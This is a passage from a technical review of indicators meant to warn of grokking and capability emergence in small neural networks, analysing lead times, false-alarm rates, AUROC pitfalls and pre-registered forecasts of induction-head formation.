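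Golwala trained no networks that were unable to grok, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Two networks had not grokked by step 20,000, but Golwala had cut their learning rate tenfold in response to the alarm. Their failure shows that a lower learning rate can delay grokking, and it would probably do so without an alarm too.

### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, also examined a network's internal states, but their measure does not need the correct answers. It tracks whether the states vary in many directions or only in a few. If p_k is the share of the total variation that lies along direction k, and there are d directions, the entropy is

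H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d

If four directions have equal shares of the variation, H is 1. If one has 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each, H is about 0.68. If one has all of it, H is 0.

In ten runs on modular addition, the entropy started at about 0.78 and had fallen to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99 percent, at step 14,360 on average. Because 0.609 is an average at the moment of grokking, some networks must still have been above it when they grokked, as were three of the five networks in a repeat with new seeds. Truong and colleagues nevertheless describe 0.609 as a threshold that every network crosses before it groks, about 1,020 steps ahead.

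The lead time comes from a different rule, which raises the alarm when the entropy drops by more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps. The alarm preceded grokking in all ten addition runs, but in only five of ten runs on the task of combining reorderings of five objects. Truong and colleagues attribute the five misses, perhaps correctly, to the short wait on this task, where the networks grokked after about 4,400 steps.

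They also used the entropy to forecast the remaining number of steps:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts grokking in about 4,700 steps. The 95 percent range around that forecast is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so grokking could be imminent or more than 10,000 steps away. The formula explains 54 percent of the variation in the time remaining before grokking.

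Truong and colleagues report an average forecast error of 4.1 percent of the whole run, measured just before grokking. At that point, predicting that the network will grok immediately would have almost no error. They also report an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, counted from when the forecast first came within 20 percent of the true grokking time. Someone following the run live could not identify that moment because they would not yet know when grokking would occur.

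The comparison of predictors leaves out the step count. The time remaining before grokking falls by one with every training step, so any quantity that declines steadily will track it to some extent. Entropy predicted it much better than weight norm did, but weight norm levels off during the wait before grokking. It is therefore unclear how much of the entropy forecast depends on the state of the network rather than on how long it has been training.

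A collapse in entropy is not enough for grokking either. In a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The network might have grokked with more training, since *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* reports multilayer perceptrons that grok on modular addition. Either way, someone who expected grokking soon after the collapse would have been wrong by tens of thousands of steps.

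To test whether grokking requires the collapse in entropy, Truong and colleagues blended each internal state with 10 percent of another example's state during training. They say this prevented the collapse, but all ten networks still grokked, about 5,000 steps later than usual. Either the blending only delayed the collapse, or networks can grok without a collapse.

Timing also depends on where researchers apply such a measure. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* applied a closely related measure, effective rank, to the weights of transformers instead of their internal states. The effective rank of one weight matrix fell around the transition, but it fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95 percent, whether the network grokked at step 6,500 or step 21,000. Effective rank therefore follows grokking closely but gives no warning of it.

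### Cascades in networks of different sizes

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, adapted a model of earthquakes, in which one slip can set off others. The calculation starts from the slope of the loss for each of a network's N weights at one moment:

1. Link the weights in an artificial web, and give each one a load equal to its slope.
2. Let every weight whose load is above a threshold, set so that 10 percent exceed it at the start, pass 30 percent of its load to its neighbors. This may push some of them over the threshold.
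3. Repeat for up to 20 rounds and count the transfers. The count is the size of the cascade.
4. Do the same for networks of several sizes, and find the exponent D for which the largest cascade grows as N^D.

The exponent D is the cascade dimension. It is 1 for random slopes with no structure, where doubling the number of weights doubles the largest cascade. On modular addition with p = 59, Wang found a D of 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it, so doubling the number of weights multiplied the largest cascade by about 2.17 before grokking and 1.89 after.

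D can't serve as an alarm on a single run, because calculating it requires networks of several sizes. Wang combined six sizes that grokked at very different times and aligned them by the epoch at which each grokked, which is possible only after they have all grokked. Without this alignment, D did not cross 1.

Wang nevertheless suggests that D could serve as an early warning, because at epoch 100 it was about 1.02 for networks that grokked and 1.75 for those that did not. But the grokking group had six chosen sizes, while the comparison group included every available size. The grokking group may also have contained networks that were already past the transition, since some of Wang's networks grokked as early as epoch 29. The comparison networks had not grokked within the training budget, but they might have done so with more training.

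On a second task, D rose through 1 instead of falling, so the direction of the change was not consistent either. The network trains on all four of that task's possible inputs, so the task cannot test generalization to unseen examples.

### Will a transition come, when, and what will it bring?

Reports of early warnings often merge three claims that each need their own evidence: that a transition will happen, when it will happen, and what ability the model will gain.

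| Indicator | Will a transition come? | When? | Which ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss oscillations | Some evidence, but the training settings could explain it | No test | No information |
| Commutator defect | Also rises in runs that don't grok | No clear link among runs with the same settings | No information |
| Class-separation ratio | No test on blocked runs | Some evidence from eight runs | Only the one in the labeled test questions |
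| Spectral entropy | Also falls in a network that did not grok | Rough forecast, with no comparison to the step count | No information |
| Cascade dimension | Comparison only with possibly unfinished runs | Needs several networks and their grokking dates | No information |

Researchers can test the first claim only if they include runs without a transition. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) therefore reports both lead times and false alarms for an indicator based on log-probabilities.

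An indicator of when grokking will occur must predict the timing more accurately than forecasts that require no measurement of the network. Two such forecasts are the average grokking step of earlier runs with the same settings and a timing law such as Kataria's. The fairest comparison is therefore among replicates, because each of these forecasts gives the same prediction for all of them.

The third claim is easy to overlook because these experiments train each network on one task, so a warning could only refer to one ability. Nam and colleagues' mixture of five parity tasks would be a better test, because researchers could check before each transition whether the indicator reveals which task the network will learn next. The problem is harder in a language model, which may be learning many things at once. A general measure such as the commutator defect might rise because the model is about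 to learn to match brackets, while the ability its developer fears is still far off or not developing at all.

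## How often do indicators raise an alarm when no transition is coming?

Golwala's class-separation alarm came before grokking in every run of the main test, but without a false-alarm rate, researchers can't tell how likely grokking is to follow the next alarm. Runs with a transition are therefore not enough to judge an indicator.

Ecologists call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, a legal term adopted in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. Suppose the blood at a crime scene matches the defendant's, and only 1 person in 1,000 has that blood type. A prosecutor who concludes that the defendant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being innocent has confused the chance that an innocent person matches with the chance that a matching person is innocent. In a city of a million, about 1,000 people match, and without other evidence any of them could have left the blood.

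A developer deciding whether to pause a run needs to know what share of an indicator's alarms come before a transition. People confuse this with the share of transitions that follow an alarm, which researchers can measure even if they study only networks that grokked.

Ecologists were prone to this mistake because lakes, coral reefs and ice ages are hard to experiment on. They often relied on historical records instead, and chose systems to study because those systems had changed state. Choosing systems by outcome can even create a false warning, as it did when Boettiger and Hastings simulated chance excursions.

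Studies of grokking often select runs in the same way. Xu trained control networks without weight decay on the SCAN and Dyck tasks, but compared them with the other networks mainly on different measurements. The lead times come only from networks that grokked.

### What each kind of control run tests

Howe divides runs without a transition into those that ran out of budget, those that learned the wrong structure, and those the experimenter designed to prevent the ability from forming. To interpret an alarm, it helps to group the runs slightly differently, by what we could learn from an alarm in each.

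| Control run | How researchers get one | What an alarm in it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | Training stops too early | Possibly a correct early warning |
| Blocked by settings | Too little data, or too little weight decay | The indicator responds to ordinary training or memorization |
| Blocked by random labels | Shuffled answers, so there is no rule to learn | The same, with no doubt that the run is blocked |
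| Look-alike | Part of the machinery forms, but the ability can't | The indicator detects the part and not the ability |

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tested an indicator based on the waves that networks use for modular addition. The indicator scores each hidden unit by how close its weights are to a single pure wave. A pure wave scores 0.5, and weights with no pattern score about 0.02 to 0.03. The indicator raised an alarm when the average score across units rose three standard deviations above its mean over a baseline period at the start of the run.

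In a simple network without attention, the alarm came before grokking in all 15 runs. The networks grokked at about step 12,600. The median lead was 10,000 steps with a baseline of 2,500 steps, 7,500 with a baseline of 5,000, and 2,500 with a baseline of 10,000. In almost every run the alarm went off as soon as the baseline ended, so the lead depended on the baseline length the researchers chose. The alarm also went off in all five networks trained on random labels.

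In transformers, the same alarm came before grokking in all 14 runs that grokked, at the two shorter baselines. It also sounded in all seven runs that had not grokked by step 25,000. The paper treats these seven as false alarms, but some may have been right. Three of the seven runs had a weight decay of 0.3, three had 0.1, and one had the usual 1.0. At 1.0, grokking took about 11,900 steps on average. If Kataria's exponent holds for these networks, grokking would take about 26,000 steps at 0.3 and 52,000 at 0.1, so training probably stopped too early in those six runs. The networks at 0.3 already answered 9 to 13 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 1 percent for guessing.

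In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained two groups of 16 networks, none of which grokked within the limit of 40,000 epochs. One group had random labels and could never have generalized. The other was trained on 25 percent of the number pairs and was probably just slow, since 11 of 16 networks grokked when trained on 30 percent of the pairs, the earliest after about 30,000 epochs.

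Opus and Lu planned to use the random-label networks to check whether continued training alone would change their measurement. But they never compared the groups at the same epochs, so they could not use the controls to tell. Timing also affects the number of false alarms, because a control that researchers watch for twice as long has more chances to raise one.

Preventing grokking by changing the training settings has a different weakness. An indicator that raises no alarm in runs without weight decay may only be detecting the missing weight decay, which the experimenter already knows about. The same problem affected the loss oscillations of Notsawo and colleagues.

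The hardest test for indicators is look-alikes, networks that have formed the relevant internal structure but still cannot generalize. Howe included look-alikes in a collection of arithmetic runs, and no forecasting rule Howe tried kept its false-alarm rate to 5 percent on this collection. The look-alikes showed more apparent progress than the successful networks did before their transitions.

### A detector with a measured false-alarm rate

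In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Ziyue Wang, Yufeng Ying and Takafumi Kanamori trained two-layer transformers on addition with p = 97, using 40 percent of the pairs. Their detector looks for periods when the network's confidence in the right answers stops changing in a simple way:

1. Every two steps, they record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, for each of 100 fixed training examples.
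2. They summarize the 100 values by 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.
3. They divide the run into windows of 500 steps. Within each window, they fit a linear rule that predicts the next readings from the last few, and keep only its strongest patterns.
4. They run the rule forward from the start of the window and compare its predictions with the real readings. The residual is the size of the errors relative to the size of the readings:

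residual = √(sum of squared errors) / √(sum of squared readings)

The residual is near zero when confidence grows or shrinks at a steady rate, because a linear rule can follow it closely, and large when the pattern changes partway through the window. The alarm sounds when the residual exceeds 10 times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

Unlike Golwala's ratio, this measurement needs no test questions. It also seems to detect something real about the network. Adding the same small amount of noise to the weights changed accuracy about three times as much in windows where the residual was high as in windows where it was low. The network may be unusually fragile while it reorganizes.

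The main pool contained 41 runs: eight seeds at each of five weight-decay settings, plus one trial run. Networks with a weight decay of 1 reached 99 percent test accuracy at step 3,398 on average. Those with a weight decay of 2 reached it by about step 1,500, which the researchers considered too early to count as grokking, so they excluded those runs. They then scored the alarm on held-out seeds. Five of these test runs grokked, and 12 had not grokked when training ended at step 6,000.

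| Alarm rule | Alarm before grokking | Alarm in the other runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window above 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Two consecutive windows above 10 times baseline (the chosen rule) | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| One window above 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

The chosen rule did only slightly better than chance. Assigning its 10 alarms at random among the 17 runs would put at least four on the five grokking runs 28 percent of the time.

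The median lead of 1,068 steps has a 95 percent interval from 142 to 2,426. With only four runs, the ends of that interval are the shortest and longest leads. The paper also gives a median of 574 steps when it includes the fifth grokking run, whose alarm came too late. These figures imply leads of about 2,430, 1,560, 570 and 140 steps, and one alarm about 230 steps after grokking. A developer who relied on the median would have had far less time than expected in two of the five runs.

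On the other four seeds, which the researchers had already used in earlier work, the same rule raised no alarm in either the five runs that grokked or the 11 that did not. The researchers had set the threshold of 10 by a rule of thumb, and they acknowledge that these seeds do not validate it. Across both groups of seeds, the alarm came in time in 4 of 10 grokking runs and sounded in 6 of the 23 runs that did not grok.

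The rate of 6 in 12 may overstate false alarms, however. The 12 controls appear to be four seeds at each of three lower weight-decay settings, and many would probably have generalized with more training. Some networks without weight decay generalized only after more than 500,000 steps, but on average such networks already answered about a third of the test questions correctly by step 6,000. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, as in Kim's law, a network with a weight decay of 0.5 would grok at about step 6,800, soon after training stopped. The controls also had 6,000 steps in which to raise an alarm, while a network that grokked at step 3,400 had only 3,400 steps to raise one in time.

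### Why a good ranking can make a poor alarm

The paper's headline figure for the same test runs is an AUROC of about 0.93. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen run that grokked scores higher than a randomly chosen run that didn't. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Five runs of one kind and 12 of the other make 60 pairs, and the detector ranked 56 correctly.

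An alarm needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't test because it measures only how well an indicator ranks runs. Suppose the grokking runs all score between 30 and 50, and the others between 12 and 29. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but an alarm set at 10 sounds in every run. If every score in the next batch of seeds is ten times lower, the AUROC is still 1, but the same alarm never sounds. A similar shift in scores may explain the difference between the two groups of seeds. Someone who has all the scores can pick a threshold of 29.5 afterward, but a developer with one run in progress has to choose one beforehand.

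The threshold isn't the whole explanation here, because the AUROC and the alarms can't come from the same score. The curve behind an AUROC plots the share of grokking runs caught against the false-alarm rate. According to the three rules in the table, the detector catches at most 40 percent of grokking runs at false-alarm rates up to 25 percent, and at most 80 percent at rates between 25 and 50 percent. Even if it caught every run at higher rates, the area would be at most

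0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80

The figure of 0.93 must therefore measure something else. It may count high residuals as correct detections even when they came after the network had grokked, when a warning is useless.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of score. When the researchers scored each run by its highest residual, on a similar pool of 22 runs, the AUROC was only 0.41. Networks without weight decay reached higher residuals than those that grokked. Total weight norm had an AUROC of 0.98 on the same pool, as would be expected if weight decay largely determined which networks grokked in time. But the researchers also turned both measurements into alarms, setting the thresholds on the earlier seeds to allow a 50 percent false-alarm rate. The residual alarm caught three of the four grokking runs in the test, with a median lead of about 270 steps, while the weight-norm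 alarm caught none.

### What an alarm is worth when transitions are rare

Under the chosen rule, 10 alarms were either timely or false, and four of them (40 percent) were timely. That share depends on the proportion of runs that grok as well as on the detector. Almost a third of the test runs grokked. If transitions were rarer, a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

Suppose that 5 percent of runs are due to change. Among 1,000 runs, 50 have a transition coming, and the detector catches 80 percent of them, or 40. It also sounds in half of the other 950, or 475. Only 40 of the 515 alarms are correct, which is about 8 percent. In general, if b is the share of runs with a transition coming,

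share of alarms that are correct = (hit rate × b) / (hit rate × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

Lowering the false-alarm rate makes an enormous difference.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 40 | 475 | 8 percent |
| 5 percent | 40 | About 48 | 46 percent |
| 1 percent | 40 | About 10 | 81 percent |

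Catching more transitions hardly helps in comparison. If the detector caught all 50 but kept its false-alarm rate of 50 percent, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only from 8 to 10 percent.

An alarm that is right 8 percent of the time still has some value, because the chance of a transition is 5 percent across all runs and only about 2 percent in runs with no alarm. This could justify a few extra tests of the model. It would be a weak reason to stop an expensive training run, and staff might start ignoring the alarms after a dozen false ones.

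These figures are also calculated as if the detector's error rates were known, but the rates are estimated from very few test runs. The 95 percent interval runs from 28 to 99.5 percent for the hit rate and from 21 to 79 percent for the false-alarm rate. The evidence is therefore consistent with an excellent detector, but also with one that raises an alarm more often when no transition is coming than when one is.

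### How many controls are enough?

A record without false alarms can still be weak evidence if it is short. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent controls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 controls, this is close to 3 divided by n.

| False alarms | Controls | 95 percent upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
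|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 percent |
| 0 | 10 | 26 percent |
| 0 | 33 | 9 percent |
| 0 | 59 | Just under 5 percent |
| 1 | 93 | Just under 5 percent |
| 0 | 299 | Just under 1 percent |

Howe's best results are in the second and third rows. An alarm based on one circuit never sounded in 10 blocked runs whose training text contained no repetition, and a rule that combines two signals never sounded in any of 33 blocked runs. These are among the strongest results for any indicator, but even the second is consistent with a false alarm in about one run in 11. Howe also requires at least five controls in each group of runs, after an earlier attempt with a single control went wrong. Five controls are enough to expose a very bad rule, but too few to show that a rule's false-alarm rate is below 5 percent.

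*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* illustrates the danger of such small groups. Its researchers tried 63 combinations of measurement, baseline length and threshold on the network without attention. Only one caught all 15 grokking runs early and raised no false alarm in the five random-label runs. It used the size of the gradient (the slope of the loss) with a baseline of 5,000 steps. With a baseline of 2,500 steps, the same measurement gave a false alarm in all five random-label runs. With 10,000, it gave three false alarms and caught only three of the 15 grokking runs early. The researchers call the result exploratory, and the best of 63 attempts could easily have passed by luck.

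Larger numbers of control runs are practical for the smallest test systems. Ootani's small network takes 67 seconds per run, so 299 runs would take less than six hours on one ordinary processor. Even if every control ran ten times as long, to make sure it was blocked, the whole set would take less than two and a half days. The same number of controls for a language model would take far more compute.

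The bounds in the table assume that the controls are independent, meaning that an alarm in one run makes an alarm in another no more likely. Runs that share a seed may break this assumption because they can start from the same weights. If the controls come in groups of m similar runs, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ measures how strongly runs in the same group agree. The 12 controls in the test of the residual appear to form four groups of three. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth only six independent runs, and if runs with the same seed always agree, they are worth four. Opus and Lu faced an extreme version of this problem. They compared each of 16 networks with every other, which gave them 120 pairs, but they point out that the information still came from only 16 independent networks.

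Runs that share a task are a greater concern than runs that share a seed. Howe's single-circuit alarm went off in none of the 10 blocked runs in one artificial language but in all 10 in another, where the circuit was useful for a different reason. Pooling the two gives a false-alarm rate of 50 percent, which is wrong for both languages. Adding hundreds of seeds in the first language would have brought the upper bound on the false-alarm rate below 1 percent without revealing the false alarms in the second.

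If a rule behaves the same way in every run of a given task, each task counts as only one independent control. Showing that the rule's false-alarm rate across tasks is below 5 percent would then require testing it on 59 different tasks without a false alarm. Those tasks would have to be chosen at random from the kinds of task on which a developer intends to use the rule.

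## Has any indicator passed a blind, pre-registered test?

One indicator has passed such a test, for a single ability in very small language models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe pre-registered a forecasting rule and then trained networks with settings on which it had not been tried. The ability appeared within the forecast range in 24 of the 25 runs. But Howe did not find a reliable warning sign for grokking in the same project, and twice made the language-model rule fail with tests designed to break it.

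To pre-register a test, researchers record the prediction, the scoring method and the pass mark before the results exist. A frozen rule is an alarm or forecast with every constant also recorded in advance, so researchers can't try many thresholds and keep the best one. Howe also registered "kill criteria", results that would count as a defeat for a whole line of work. Four of these occurred, three in the work on grokking, and Howe reports all four.

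### Three defeats on grokking

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) describes how to make networks grok early, late or not at all with nearly the same training. Howe's collection contains 466 grokking runs. Howe trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using 30 percent of the pairs. Most of the networks had a second loss that pushed the internal states of examples in the same group closer together. In the main comparison, Howe varied only how the examples were grouped.

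| Grouping in the second loss | Runs that grokked within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| No second loss | 10 of 10 |
| Same value of a + b (the right answer) | 22 of 30 |
| Same value of a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |

Grouping by a − b is wrong for this task, but it uses the same waves as addition, which probably explains why it did little harm. A network can fit the random grouping only by memorizing it.

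The runs with random groups are demanding controls, because their second loss has the same form and strength as in networks that grok. An indicator that responds to any tightening of clusters could raise an alarm in both kinds of run. However, the runs with random groups might have grokked with more training, since they stopped at 50,000 epochs, only 2.5 times the median grokking time of networks without a second loss. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) extends the method to multiplication, subtraction and parity, and to a second loss that uses only the fact that a + b equals b + a.

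The first defeat was the failure of every rule to keep false alarms to 5 percent in a collection that included look-alikes.

The second failure came when Howe moved calibrated alarms to a different domain and found that the fitted thresholds worked only under the conditions that produced them. A researcher can silence an alarm in blocked runs by raising its threshold, but the right threshold depends on the task and the training settings. The alarm may sound in every blocked run if the indicator's values double on a new task, or never sound if they halve.

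The third failure was a probe that needed no correct answers. Such a probe would be especially useful because a developer could apply it without knowing which ability was coming. It failed its confirmation test because it had been detecting Howe's interventions rather than signs that generalization was approaching. This can easily happen when a collection includes altered runs. If most of the networks that grok early have a second loss, and that loss visibly rearranges their internal states, any measure of rearrangement will seem to predict early grokking.

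### A forecast for copying

In the second half of the project, Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. An induction head can work only after a previous-token head has marked each position with the token before it. Howe therefore used the formation of the previous-token head as the alarm and successful copying as the event.

The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds, trained on an artificial language, along with 15 blocked runs.

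Networks with earlier alarms learned to copy earlier. The rank correlation between alarm time and learning time was 0.977, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15 percent of the training before the event.

This is much better evidence than earlier indicators provided. Because all 30 runs had the same settings, a rule based on the step count or on a timing law would have given every run the same forecast. If the relationship between alarm and event is roughly linear, a correlation of 0.977 leaves a typical error about 21 percent as large as the error from always guessing the average (√(1 − 0.977²) ≈ 0.21). The corresponding figure for Golwala's class-separation ratio was about 53 percent, and that assumes the forecast is fitted and tested on the same eight runs.

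Howe also compared the alarm with the training loss. The best loss threshold ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead time was only 50 steps. Howe calls this a "nowcast", since it detects the transition roughly as it happens. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only measure of success, and the two indicators would have scored equally well on it. Howe lists this as a mistake in the registration and now reports correlation and lead time together.

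The closest earlier forecast, the timing equation of Aoyama and colleagues, can't distinguish between seeds. They found that seeds made little difference, but their checkpoints were too far apart to show small differences. For most of the relevant period, they saved one every 10 million tokens, or about every 610 steps at a batch size of 16 and a text length of 1,024. Howe measured the circuits much more often. Even so, the seeds in Howe's experiment varied only just enough to be worth forecasting, with a spread 0.01 above the minimum Howe had registered.

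### Turning the alarm into a range of dates

A developer needs to know how far off the event might be as well as which run will come first. Howe used conformal intervals, which turn the errors of past forecasts into a range for the next one. A simple version works like this:

1. Train some calibration runs and record the gap between alarm and event in each.
2. Note the shortest and the longest gap.
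3. When the alarm sounds in a new run, forecast that the event will come after a gap somewhere between those two.

With 15 calibration runs, the new run makes 16. If it comes from the same source as the others, its gap is equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest among the 16. The forecast fails only if the new gap is the shortest or the longest, so it succeeds with a probability of 14/16, or 87.5 percent. This reasoning doesn't require the gaps to follow any particular distribution.

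The guarantee holds only if the new run resembles the old ones. If the experimenter changes the learning rate, every new gap could be longer than the longest old one. Howe therefore tested frozen rules on new settings, in tests the paper calls gates. Each gate had a pass mark, and Howe recorded the rule before the runs existed.

| Test | What was new | Events inside the forecast range | Lowest plausible true rate |
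|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Only the seed | 15 of 15 | 82 percent |
| First gate | Training configuration | 10 of 10 | 74 percent |
| Second gate | Training configuration | 9 of 10 | 61 percent |
| Third gate | Learning rate | 5 of 5 | 55 percent |

The last column is the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. Each test is small enough to be compatible with a rule that fails fairly often. If we pool the three gates, the true rate is probably above 82 percent, but pooling combines different configurations and two versions of the rule.

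The first two gates were also easier to pass than they look. Howe later found that the changes made in them had hardly affected how long the networks took to learn copying, so a forecast that ignored the networks and repeated the dates of the original runs might also have done well. A forecast range can also succeed by being wide, so the share of events that fall inside it means little unless its width is given.

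### A language that sets off false alarms

The previous-token head is only one part of the induction circuit, and a network might build it for another reason. Howe designed an artificial language to make this happen.

In the original language, the next token depends only on the current one, except in repeated passages, so the token before the current one is useful only for copying. If the experimenter removes the repetition, training no longer favors a previous-token head, and the alarm does not go off.

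In the trap language, the next token depends on the last two. For example, AB might usually be followed by X, and CB by Y. To predict the token after B well, a network needs to use the token before B too. A previous-token head therefore helps even if the network never sees a repeated passage.

This is why the simple alarm sounded in all 10 blocked runs in this language. It correctly detected the head, but copying wasn't about to develop. Howe had preregistered this test as an attack on the rule.

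The repaired rule requires that, at the same evaluation, the previous-token head has formed and a behavioral measure that gives partial credit shows progress toward copying. Each signal alone gives false alarms in some conditions, but the combination gave none in either language. In the trap language, it also put the successful runs in the right order, with a rank correlation of 1.000.

The original alarm relied only on the network's internals, but the combined rule can fire only after the ability has begun to affect behavior. It may therefore be useless for an ability that doesn't show in any behavioral score until it arrives. The rule was also devised in response to the failure it fixes, so its clean record on the trap runs is weaker evidence than a clean record on new runs. The third gate did include new blocked runs, and there were no false alarms.

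### From a fixed gap to a proportional one

Howe's first forecasts placed the transition a roughly fixed number of steps after the alarm. To find out what determines this gap, Howe changed the learning rate and the batch size. Each change altered the gap by a factor of about 2.3. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

This ruled out the simplest explanations. If the gap were a fixed number of steps, neither change should have affected it. If it were a fixed amount of text, halving the batch size should have doubled the number of steps, but changing the learning rate should have had no effect. Howe had registered a procedure for choosing between explanations, and it selected none. This was the fourth kill criterion to be met.

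Howe then compared all 80 runs that had a usable alarm. They covered both languages, and the slowest took about three times as long as the fastest to learn copying. On average, the alarm came after 84.3 percent of the steps before the event. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives the proportional law:

step of the event ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

Howe forecasts that copying will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,000, that means between steps 5,550 and 6,800, most likely around step 5,950, which would leave 550 to 1,800 steps to act.

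| Alarm | Event if the gap is always 975 steps | Event under the proportional law | Forecast range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 2,975 | 2,380 | 2,220 to 2,720 |
| Step 5,000 | 5,975 | 5,950 | 5,550 to 6,800 |
| Step 10,000 | 10,975 | 11,900 | 11,100 to 13,600 |

The two rules nearly agree for an alarm at step 5,000, which is typical of the original runs, so the first two gates couldn't reveal that the fixed gap was wrong. The rules disagree when networks learn much faster or slower.

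Howe found the proportional law by looking back at finished runs, so it had to be tested on new ones. In the third gate, Howe fixed the range, then trained five networks at a learning rate no earlier run had used. All five learned to copy within the range, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the step at which the alarm fired.

The frozen range was easy to hit, however. It included all 80 runs Howe had already seen, in which the alarm came after 73.9 to 89.8 percent of the steps before the event (multipliers of 1.11 to 1.35). A constant gap of 975 steps would also have fallen within the range for any alarm between about steps 2,700 and 8,900. The 80 earlier runs are better evidence for a proportional gap, because their multipliers stayed within these limits even though the gap varied by more than a factor of two.

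The forecast's width also limits how much it adds when the settings are familiar. The original 30 networks all learned to copy within 1,750 steps of one another, so someone with those results could forecast the next run without measuring anything inside it. The proportional law narrows the range to 1,250 steps for an alarm at step 5,000. The law is more useful when the settings are new, because the earlier timings may then be far off, while the forecast adjusts to when the alarm occurs in the new run.

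Nobody has yet explained why the alarm comes consistently at about five-sixths of the way. Howe hypothesizes that the previous-token head, copying and other patterns in the data compete to shape the same weights.

### How blind were the gates?

Howe calls the gates "blind" because the rule was on record before the runs existed, whereas in a drug trial the word usually means that the people judging the results don't know who received the drug. A program applied the rule and calculated the score, so Howe's hopes could have little effect on the result once training began.

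Predicting results that don't exist yet is a stronger test than holding back some of the data. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) recommends treating only later years and real-time forecasts as fully out-of-sample, because forecasters may already have adjusted their models to past weather. Researchers who study training can get new data for such a test by starting another run.

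*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) shows the weakness of relying on held-out configurations. The researchers wanted to predict from early measurements whether training would succeed. They set aside 20 percent of their configurations before building any predictor and used them only once. But some of these were probably similar to those used for development, which may partly explain why the predictions were already good after very little training.

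*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), a study of forecasting in science, separates exploration, tests on past cases, and predictions whose outcome nobody knows yet. It bases its claims about future performance only on the last kind. By this standard, Howe's 80-run analysis is exploration. The 15 held-out runs are a test on past cases, since Howe acknowledges that the seeds in that stage weren't blind. The evidence about new runs comes from the 25 runs in the gates.

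An experimenter who freezes a rule can still choose how to test it. Howe decided which settings to change, and the first two choices happened to be favorable. *Two failed pre-registered predictions*, a blog post about what small transformers represent internally, calls this freedom the obvious weakness of committing predictions to one's own repository. Such predictions can still fail in public. One prediction in the post was that a network trained on mazes would keep almost no record of the starting cell, scoring at most 0.10 above an untrained network. The measured difference was 0.152, and because the threshold was already public, the author had to weaken the theory.

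Another weakness is that Howe registered the rules in a public repository that Howe controls. According to its dated commits, the plan and kill criteria came before the code, each rule came before its test runs, and the verdicts came last. But no outsider checked that Howe hadn't trained similar networks privately first. There is no sign of this, and Howe's long list of failures makes selective reporting less likely. Still, a dishonest researcher could easily do it, because the runs need only one consumer graphics card.

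Other recent studies have used stronger safeguards:

- The fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has a registration with the Open Science Framework, an outside archive, as well as a commit. This makes the date more credible, though an archive can't detect private trial runs either.
- In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks trained on fluid flow, software refused to open the sealed test data unless the registered plan was committed and unmodified. A frozen script then opened each set once.
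- For *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, researchers trained three replication runs but have not evaluated, inspected or plotted them. They are keeping these runs for predictions that are already on record.

All of these still depend partly on trust in the researchers. Howe's test would be most convincing if someone else chose the settings and seeds after the rule was frozen, then trained the networks and scored the forecasts. One person did all of this in the gates, for one ability.

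### A registered test that gave no verdict

Pre-registration can't correct a faulty measurement, as Opus and Lu found in a study of grokking. They asked whether separately trained networks become more or less alike when they grok. This kind of comparison comes from the physics of spin glasses, disordered magnets that can settle into many different arrangements. Physicists compare independent copies of a spin glass, and if the similarities between copies form several clusters instead of one, the system probably has several distinct kinds of arrangement.

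Opus and Lu trained 16 networks in each of four configurations and registered the following plan:

1. For each pair of networks, reorder the hidden units so that the two match as closely as possible. The numbering of the units is arbitrary, so without this step even equivalent networks could look unrelated.
2. Measure how similar the weights are, once after memorization and once after grokking.
3. Test whether the distribution of similarities has moved toward or away from a single peak.
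4. Give no verdict if calculations with ordinary and double precision differ by more than one part in a million for more than 5 percent of pairs.

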